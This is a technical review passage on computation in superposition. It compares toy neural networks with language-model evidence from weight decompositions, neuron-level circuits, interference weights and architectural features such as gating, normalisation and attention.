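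Adler and colleagues' larger tests show little gain from sharing. They used networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each AND had four inputs. Training errors started to build up once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. From this, they conclude that the networks had run out of room for channels and had no other method. The hand-designed construction can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, but only in very large networks and with just two inputs per AND.

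### A yes/no output can make separate results unnecessary

A network with one yes/no output may not need to compute separate ANDs. The forum post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* gives an example in which a network receives a first name and a last name and has to decide whether they belong to the same one of eight famous athletes.

The post's two researchers first designed a network with six neurons, in which each athlete activates a different set of three. They then trained a network of the same size and found that it used this method only in part. Its other neurons used a trick. Each first name gets a number, and the matching last name gets the same number with a minus sign:

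| Name | Number |
|---|---|
| Babe | +1 |
| Ruth | −1 |
| Peyton | +2 |
| Manning | −2 |

The numbers for "Babe Ruth" add up to 0, while those for "Peyton Ruth" add up to 1. One neuron activates if the sum is positive and another if it is negative, and either activation counts as evidence against the pair. With exact arithmetic, these two neurons can recognise any number of athletes, provided that no two athletes share a first or last name.

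This method doesn't preserve which athlete the network recognised, so a later layer could not get the athlete's sport, for example, from these two neurons. The researchers suggest that the other method may be necessary when later layers have to use the result. A network that only has to produce one answer is therefore a poor model of a layer that has to write many separate results for later use.

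### Which networks had to compress their outputs

Most of the toy networks have plenty of room for their results, unlike a layer in a language model:

| Trained network | Results to deliver | Space for the results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs with a residual stream | 100 | 1,000 dimensions |
| 100 ReLUs with L⁴ loss | 100 | 100 separate outputs |
| Universal AND | 4,950 | A separate output for each pair |
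| Output channels | 1 or 2 verdicts | 1 or 2 separate outputs |
| Name recognition | 1 verdict | 1 output |

Write-back noise can't arise if every result has its own output. The first network in the table does have shared dimensions, but it has ten of them for every result.

The two-output case is slightly closer to a real layer. Adler and colleagues trained 32 neurons to evaluate two formulas at once, each with eight ANDs of four inputs. The network got both answers right on 97.3% of test inputs and formed channels for both formulas. Adler and colleagues treat several outputs as a possible stand-in for a second hidden layer. But the network still outputs only whether each formula is true, not which of its ANDs made it true.

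Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained two networks that had to compress their results. In one, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, reading from and writing to a 50-dimensional stream. The other had 500 neurons, 1,000 functions and a 500-dimensional stream. The unevenness of the error was 0.20 in the smaller network and 0.06 in the larger one, compared with 0.03 when the stream had 1,000 dimensions for 100 functions. So these networks did not simply ignore half the functions.

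Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this an indication of superposition, not a confirmation, because they checked only how evenly the error was spread and did not examine the output weights of these two networks. Both networks had only two results per neuron, and at that ratio the single-layer estimate puts write-back noise at about the same level as ordinary storage interference. Even these runs therefore don't reach the range in which writing results back should add much more noise than storing them.

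Gibson's network in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* compresses its outputs more strongly, because its vocabulary is much larger than the width of its stream. It receives several tokens with different strengths and has to give them all the same probability. In a suitably rotated basis, the stream starts as a weighted sum of the tokens' binary codes. Some coordinates are too large, either because codes overlap there or because a token is strong. The neurons subtract the excess, so all the coordinates in use end up with similar values.

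The network uses the same code for its outputs as for its inputs. The pattern of negative output weights exactly matches the pattern of large positive input weights, so each neuron corrects the same part of the code that it reads. Most inputs produce almost no error, unlike the steady background noise in the theory. Occasionally, though, the codes of the present tokens together cover the whole code of an absent token, and the network treats the absent token as present.

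This is the clearest case of a trained network arranging its output weights for a narrow stream. However, the network cleans up features already in the stream and does not compute new ones, such as ANDs, so it doesn't have to add thousands of new results to the stream, each with its own readout error. Gibson can't fully explain why the final probabilities are nearly equal.

### Adding noise to the inputs

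Linsefors first trained one-layer toy models with exact inputs, and each circuit used many of the neurons. She and Bushnaq recommend adding noise to the inputs. When she did this and trained the models again, each circuit connected to only a few neurons, as the two had predicted.

Linsefors described the evidence as very preliminary and the experiment as a work in progress, and she gave no measurements. She had trained the networks on squared error, which she thought was probably the wrong loss for this purpose. This loss may lead a network to place two circuits on exactly the same neurons and do little to distinguish them, which she didn't consider computation in superposition. She argued that this shouldn't affect the need to keep noise from growing, so she still counted the result as weak evidence for the prediction. She planned to repeat the experiment with a better setup.

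The other trained networks only partly support her prediction. Newgas's network had exact inputs and used all its neurons for every result, as she would expect. The L⁴ network also had exact inputs but used only five to seven neurons per feature. Sparse connections therefore depend on the loss as well as the noise, and perhaps also on weight decay. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the noise and the loss independently on the same task.

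Added noise also can't fully replace a second layer. In a deep network, one layer's output weights determine much of the noise in the next. Training could reduce this noise, for example by finding better write directions, or make the next layer less sensitive to it. Noise added from outside stays the same whatever output weights the network learns, so the experiment can show how a layer handles noisy inputs, but not how it learns to write its results with less noise.

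### A network with two layers

Nearly all these networks have only one computing layer, so the large error that first appears at layer 2 doesn't occur in them. Their success shows that training can find weights that share neurons, but it gives little evidence about whether another layer could use the results.

Braun and colleagues also trained a version of their network with two layers of 25 neurons each. It behaved much like the original, with neurons in both layers contributing to the same output. But all 100 ReLUs depend only on the original inputs, which the second layer can still read from the stream, so it never has to use a result that the first layer computed. This network also kept the residual connection and the random directions, so overlaps in the stream may explain its performance as well.

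## What the theory predicts for MLP output weights, and what language models show

Each layer of a language model has to fit its results into a narrow residual stream, and later layers have to compute with them. Most toy networks avoid both problems. If language models compute in superposition, their weights should show it in the number of separate results each layer writes, the number of results that share a write direction, the number of neurons each computation uses, and the unwanted connections that remain. The available measurements come mostly from research with other aims, so they test the noise formulas only indirectly.

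### How many results a layer writes

Bushnaq, Mendel and Linsefors state that the number of separate circuits can't be much larger than the number of weights. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, has a residual stream with 768 dimensions and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. The output weights of one layer contain about 2.4 million numbers, which would allow up to a few million results.

In the single-layer derivation, each result k adds the matrix ψₖrₖᵀ to the output weights W_out, where rₖ reads the result from the neurons and ψₖ is its write direction. This matrix has rank one, so it computes one number from its input and writes it along one direction. If a layer handles its results separately, we can count them by splitting W_out into rank-one pieces.

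Finding the right pieces is difficult because we can write any matrix with 768 rows as a sum of 768 rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, most of which have nothing to do with how the model works. A useful method has to find pieces that the model uses on different inputs, and it has to allow for more than 768 of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that allows for more than 768 pieces, so it could in principle detect computation in superposition.

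When Bushnaq and Linsefors published their rotation test in December 2025, Bushnaq mentioned very early results from splitting models like GPT-2 small into rank-one pieces. These models rarely seemed to have even as many pieces as a layer has neurons. He guessed that much wider models have more circuits relative to their neurons.

A fuller count came in 2026, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method works as follows.

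1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken or remove the unimportant pieces, partly at random and partly in the combinations that do the most damage. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same.
4. Penalise the number of important pieces per token, with an extra penalty for pieces that are important often.

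They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which has the same stream width and number of neurons per layer as GPT-2 small. They made 38,912 pieces available, of which the model needed 9,972:

| Layer | Pieces in use | Average for each of the six matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 618 |
| 1 | 848 | 141 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 324 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 579 |

Each layer has six matrices, four in attention and two in the MLP. In layer 1, the attention matrices use 15, 48, 226 and 97 pieces, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer partly failed, so 462 may not be typical.

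The totals still limit what the other MLP matrices can contain. Layer 2's six matrices together have fewer pieces than the layer has neurons. In layers 0 and 3, only the output matrix could have more pieces than the layer has neurons, because the researchers made 3,072 pieces available for each input matrix and 3,584 for each output matrix. That would require nearly all of the layer's pieces to be in the output matrix.

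The low totals don't seem to result from these limits. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available pieces. The number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, compared with the model's 12,288 neurons.

If these counts are right, write-back noise is a minor problem for this model. Even an output matrix with all 3,584 pieces in use would have only 1.2 results per neuron. By the single-layer estimate, its write-back noise would be about as large as ordinary storage interference. A layer with fewer results than neurons has no lower bound on readout errors, so it could in principle avoid the noise entirely.

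### Why the count may be too low

Memorised facts are the most obvious gap in the count. It leaves out pieces that are used very rarely, and a model may use a particular fact less than once in a million tokens.

The pieces also don't reproduce the whole model. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71, but the loss rises to 2.94 when each token uses only the pieces with an importance above zero. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, and it might have learned many more computations in the other 88%.

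One rank-one piece can contain several circuits. In an example based on the ping-pong network, 64 circuits form groups of eight that share either their source neurons or their target neurons. The eight matrices in a group sum to a rank-one matrix, so minimising the number of pieces gives no reason to separate them. The extra penalty on pieces that are often important is meant to encourage such splits. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces served two unrelated computations, one when the piece's input was positive and the other when negative.

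The method may also be biased against the kind of computation the theory describes. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each leave an error of 0.01 in some reading. With random signs, the errors add up to about 0.3. But if an adversary removes every circuit with a negative error, the errors from the remaining circuits, roughly 500, add up to about 5. A decomposition that correctly separated these circuits would then fail the test in step 3. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can exploit interference in this way, and they don't think complete robustness is desirable. Their own decomposition holds up fairly well against 20 steps of adversarial search but fails badly after 160.

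Counting the pieces in an output weight assumes that the weight is a sum of separately written results, and Bushnaq no longer expects this to be true of most output weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why the contributions of different circuits may not add up to the actual weight. Suppose that a network has to double two features, which it stores in one number as f₁ − f₂. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If we gave each feature its own contribution to the weight, each contribution would be 2 and their sum would be 4 instead of 2. They suspect that shared weights often behave more like the maximum of the separate contributions than like their sum.

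### Larger models

It is hard to tell whether wider models have more pieces per neuron, as Bushnaq guessed. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that decomposing a large model completely takes vast amounts of computing power. Their method therefore finds only the pieces that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large component. This can isolate a particular mechanism but doesn't count all the pieces in the model.

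*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to single matrices from larger models. An AI judge saw five texts and had to pick the only one on which a given piece was inactive. It succeeded 20% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. So even if the method had produced a count for these matrices, the pieces would have had little recognisable meaning.

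Cao and colleagues' own method also learns to represent the model's activations as a sparse set of features, and it links each feature to one piece of the weights. With these pieces, the judge was right 62% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Qwen. But the researchers chose the number of pieces in advance, using 36,864 for an MLP output matrix in Gemma, or four times the number of neurons in the layer, so this number is not a measure of how many results the layer writes.

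The same problem affects transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with a larger number of sparsely active units. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more units, the number in use rose almost in proportion. Good interpretability scores also don't show that a set of features is the right one. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

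### Results that share a write direction

Linsefors and Bushnaq speculate that language models can memorise so many facts, even though independent circuits are so hard to accommodate, because many of the lookups are not independent. For example, the lookups for the Eiffel Tower's city and France's capital both return "Paris", and every lookup with that answer could use the same neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq also speculate that lookups need only a few layers, so errors have less time to accumulate.

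The single-layer derivation shows why the lookups have to share neurons as well as a write direction. Suppose 100 lookups return "Paris", each with its own readout vector and a typical error of 0.016. If the layer writes all 100 results along one direction, the errors add up there to about 0.16. Sharing the direction also doesn't reduce the noise that the lookups send to other features.

If the lookups share neurons, however, the layer no longer needs to distinguish between them. A neuron can respond to both the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France without causing an error, because the answer to both is "Paris". The whole group then needs only one readout, so the number of results in the noise formula is the number of different answers rather than the number of questions. A million facts with 10,000 different answers would need 10,000 results. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, this reduces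 the ratio of write-back noise to storage interference from about 16 to 1.6.

The hand-coded memorisation network in *Challenge* uses this arrangement, with a set of neurons for each label rather than for each fact. It shows that the arrangement can work, but not that trained networks use it.

Cao and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small that looks similar. One piece of the input weights in layer 7 is active in texts about NBC, ABC and Fox. The piece of the output weights most strongly connected to it is active in news-related texts more broadly, and the features it affects in later layers include news, papers and tabloids. The output piece is thus less specific than the input piece, as we would expect if other news-related inputs also feed into it. But this is a single example, and it concerns a broad topic rather than a lookup with one correct answer.

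The measure of connection strength between two pieces multiplies the first piece's average output on inputs where the second is in use by the dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. A high score can identify a likely path through the layer. To show that the second piece depends on the first, researchers would have to change the first and check that the second responds.

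Bushnaq and colleagues made such a change in their small model, though for a different purpose. They altered the direction in which one piece writes, which changed the emoticons the model predicted. So at least some write directions have a specific effect, but we can't tell from this how many different situations lead to the same direction.

Each transcoder unit reads one direction and writes another, and in larger transcoders several units often write in similar directions, which could be mistaken for sharing. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a transcoder of about 4,000 units with one of about 32,000, 57% of the units in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger one. A group of "Paris" lookups would look like this, since its units would have different inputs and the same output. The pattern could also result from feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder divides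 one of the model's features into narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues favour feature splitting as the explanation. In their own method, only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match when they made eight times as many pieces available.

Factual recall offers a more direct test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that has to name the capital of the state containing a given city. It reports small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and finds that changing their activations could change the model's answer. If all the cities in Texas use the same "Texas" neurons, that would be an example of sharing. Steering the neurons for one city does not establish this, since each city could have its own set that leads to the same result.

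### How many neurons a circuit uses

Linsefors expects circuits in superposition to use few neurons, because every neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. Arora and colleagues give the clearest evidence that some behaviours of a language model depend on few neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the subject's number to find the relevant neurons, and 40 other pairs to test them.

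1. For every neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the choice of verb.
2. They kept the neurons with the highest scores.
3. They fixed all other neurons at their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

They also ran the reverse test, fixing the selected neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron more than once if it matters at several positions in the sentence. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The result also held when they selected the neurons without using paired sentences.

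The number of neurons needed depends on the method used to estimate each neuron's effect. An older method, which averages over ten intermediate points between the two sentences, needed more neurons for the same accuracy. The better method makes a single pass through a simplified model that holds constant the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested their choice on the original model.

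Circuit size depends even more on which units the circuit is made of. With the older method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. A likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a computation can line up with individual neurons. After W_out, the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special role, so a result written along an arbitrary direction changes hundreds of coordinates, even if only a few neurons produced it.

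This fits Linsefors's expectation, but it would also fit a model in which each neuron has a single job and nothing is in superposition. The theory predicts that many circuits share neurons while each uses only a few, and we can't test for sharing by looking at a circuit for one behaviour. Finding a neuron that responds to several unrelated things wouldn't be enough to show superposition either. As Shi and colleagues point out, this can also happen when a layer's features are perpendicular but don't line up with its neurons.

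The test also favours small circuits. It measures only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, so it leaves out neurons that help the model predict that a verb comes next. Fixing the remaining neurons at their average preserves whatever they contribute equally across all the sentences. Training can also give each feature only a few neurons even when there is no noise from earlier layers to suppress, as one of the toy networks showed.

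Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured sharing itself. For each pair of pieces in an input matrix, they multiplied their overlap in the neurons they feed by how often both are strongly active on the same tokens. In layer 0, most of these products were much smaller than a piece's product with itself. The large ones mostly came from closely related pieces or from a few pieces that interact with almost everything. Layer 1 had many more large values, another sign that its decomposition may have failed.

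A small product can mean that two pieces use different neurons, or that they share neurons but are rarely active together. Computation in superposition requires the second case, which is possible here because each token uses only about 205 of the 9,972 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measurement crude and suspect that their method favours pieces with few interactions, since these are easier to remove without damage.

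### Why many neurons can be active at once

In GPT-2, about 20% of the MLP neurons are active on a typical input, far more than should be active in Linsefors and Bushnaq's rotation network. They don't treat this as evidence against computation in superposition, because the low activity in their network comes from the particular way it suppresses noise.

Even with that method, GPT-2's activity of 20% seems compatible with modest superposition. By the rough count for the corrected construction, the noise that inactive circuits pass to one another starts to grow when the fraction of open neurons, multiplied by the number of circuit neurons per large neuron, exceeds 1. With 20% open, a layer could hold circuits with up to five times as many neurons in total as the layer has. This estimate ignores other sources of noise.

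A layer can have more active neurons if it suppresses noise with pairs such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose output stays at 1 for any x above 1. When x is above 1, both neurons pass on the noise, but W_out writes their outputs along the same direction with opposite signs, so the noise cancels before it reaches the stream.

Such pairs should therefore be recognisable in the weights, though Linsefors and Bushnaq don't say so explicitly. The two neurons would have input weights in the same direction, different biases and output weights in opposite directions. A layer of GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million pairs of neurons, few enough to check them all.

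The studies of circuits and weight pieces don't show whether language models contain these pairs. Arora and colleagues score neurons one at a time, so the two members of a pair would appear as separate neurons with opposite effects. The neurons that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noticed in 2021, which seem to erase what they read, are different because each works alone. Finding such pairs wouldn't prove that they suppress noise, because a layer could also use them to turn a gradual quantity into a yes/no feature, whether or not its circuits share neurons.

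The cancellation is also less exact in models such as GPT-2 that use the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU with no completely flat part. If we replace both ReLUs in such a pair with GELUs, noise that raises x from 3 to 3.2 changes the output by about 0.013 instead of zero. A neuron with an input of −2 counts as off but still passes on about a tenth of a small disturbance. These errors could add up over many layers and circuits, so results that depend on exact zeros may not hold for these models.

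### Interference weights

Overlapping directions should also affect the connections between features. If one layer writes a feature along the direction ψ and a later layer reads another feature with the vector v, the dot product v · ψ is the strength of the direct connection between them. In a 768-dimensional stream, the connection between two unrelated features typically has a strength of about 0.04, positive or negative. A model with 10,000 features has 100 million such connections, nearly all of them slightly different from zero.

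Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights. These weights affect what the model computes and may be one cause of its vulnerability to adversarial inputs. But they did not arise in training because of any usefulness, and at best they do no harm. Reading an algorithm from the weights requires separating them from the useful connections.

Olah and colleagues propose two definitions:

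- **Compared with an ideal model:** The interference is the difference between the observed connection and the one the model would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions.
- **By effect on the loss:** A connection is real if removing it makes the model's predictions worse. Otherwise it is interference.

The definitions can disagree, and both take a lot of compute to apply. The first requires optimising a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, which needs a large amount of data, and the second requires a separate test for every entry. Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, so either definition would involve at least 100 trillion connections.

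Both definitions are practical to use in small networks. Olah and colleagues stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and treated each feature's connection to itself as the computation. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, these real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in the connections from a one-layer language model's features to the tokens it predicts.

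Comparing two training runs is one way to tell real connections from interference weights, but interference weights are not always random. In the toy network, they became more regular with longer training. In language models, researchers also have to match the features of one model with those of the other, and any mistake in the matching makes a real connection look inconsistent.

Discarding all small weights doesn't work in general. In the language model, a feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, had real and unwanted connections of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this with a toy network that had to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions. They then compared several inexpensive ways to find the real weights:

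- the size of the weight
- its average effect on the feature it feeds
- the same effect, counted more heavily when that feature is strongly active
- how often the weight has an effect

These methods looked more promising when the researchers judged them by how much of the useful effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, because they can miss many unimportant weights and lose little of that effect.

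Correlations between features make the task harder. Another toy network had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never appeared together. The connections between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were strongly negative. Interference between features that never appear together doesn't increase the loss, so there is no training pressure to reduce it. Large weights can therefore be pure interference. For the same reason, formulas based on random directions may overestimate how much noise occurs in a trained model.

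The researchers present all of this as preliminary and have doubts about their own definitions. Features found in real models are rarely perfectly clean, so a connection that looks like interference may slightly help with some secondary meaning of a feature. An ideal model with more room might also learn connections that the original never learned to represent. They think safety research can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced.

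Interference weights are good evidence that features overlap, but much weaker evidence of write-back noise, because features that a layer only stores produce them too. Write-back noise also requires readout errors on many results that should be zero, and the connection between two features doesn't show whether those errors occur. To detect the noise, researchers would have to measure what W_out writes for those results.

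Experiments that remove pieces of the output weights come closer to such a measurement. Cao and colleagues did this in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, removing the pieces with the strongest effect on one feature of the layer's output. That feature changed by 0.013 times as much as other features did, a ratio 2.7 times higher than when they removed the same number of random pieces. Overlapping write directions would explain the large side effects, but so would pieces that combine several results, or a piece whose single result legitimately contributes to many features.

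### Gates, normalisation and attention

Most of the theory uses plain ReLU networks, and modern language models differ from them in ways that affect the noise. Llama 3.1 uses gated neurons. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, applies a smooth activation function called the SiLU to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other. If both readings should be zero but each contains an error of 0.1, the output is only about 0.005, so gated neurons can shrink small errors in inactive circuits without a threshold. But if an active circuit opens the gate, noise in the other reading passes through as it does in a ReLU network. Sharing neurons therefore still adds noise, and the best constructions for gated layers may differ from those for ReLU layers.

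Normalisation rescales the stream before each layer reads it. It multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't separate them by itself, but it does change their size relative to the biases. When more results or noise lengthen the stream's vector, rescaling makes each feature smaller. A threshold that works when few features are active may then be too high when many are. A network could use this to switch off weak signals, but the same effect could also switch off correct ones.

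Attention can suppress some noise when it selects which tokens to read from. The softmax makes a token's weight fall exponentially as its score drops, so a token whose score is 5 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top token's weight. Small errors in low scores therefore hardly matter, and attention can keep noise on irrelevant tokens from spreading. But it copies information from the selected tokens through linear maps, which also copy any noise along the directions they read. An MLP layer still has to remove that noise.
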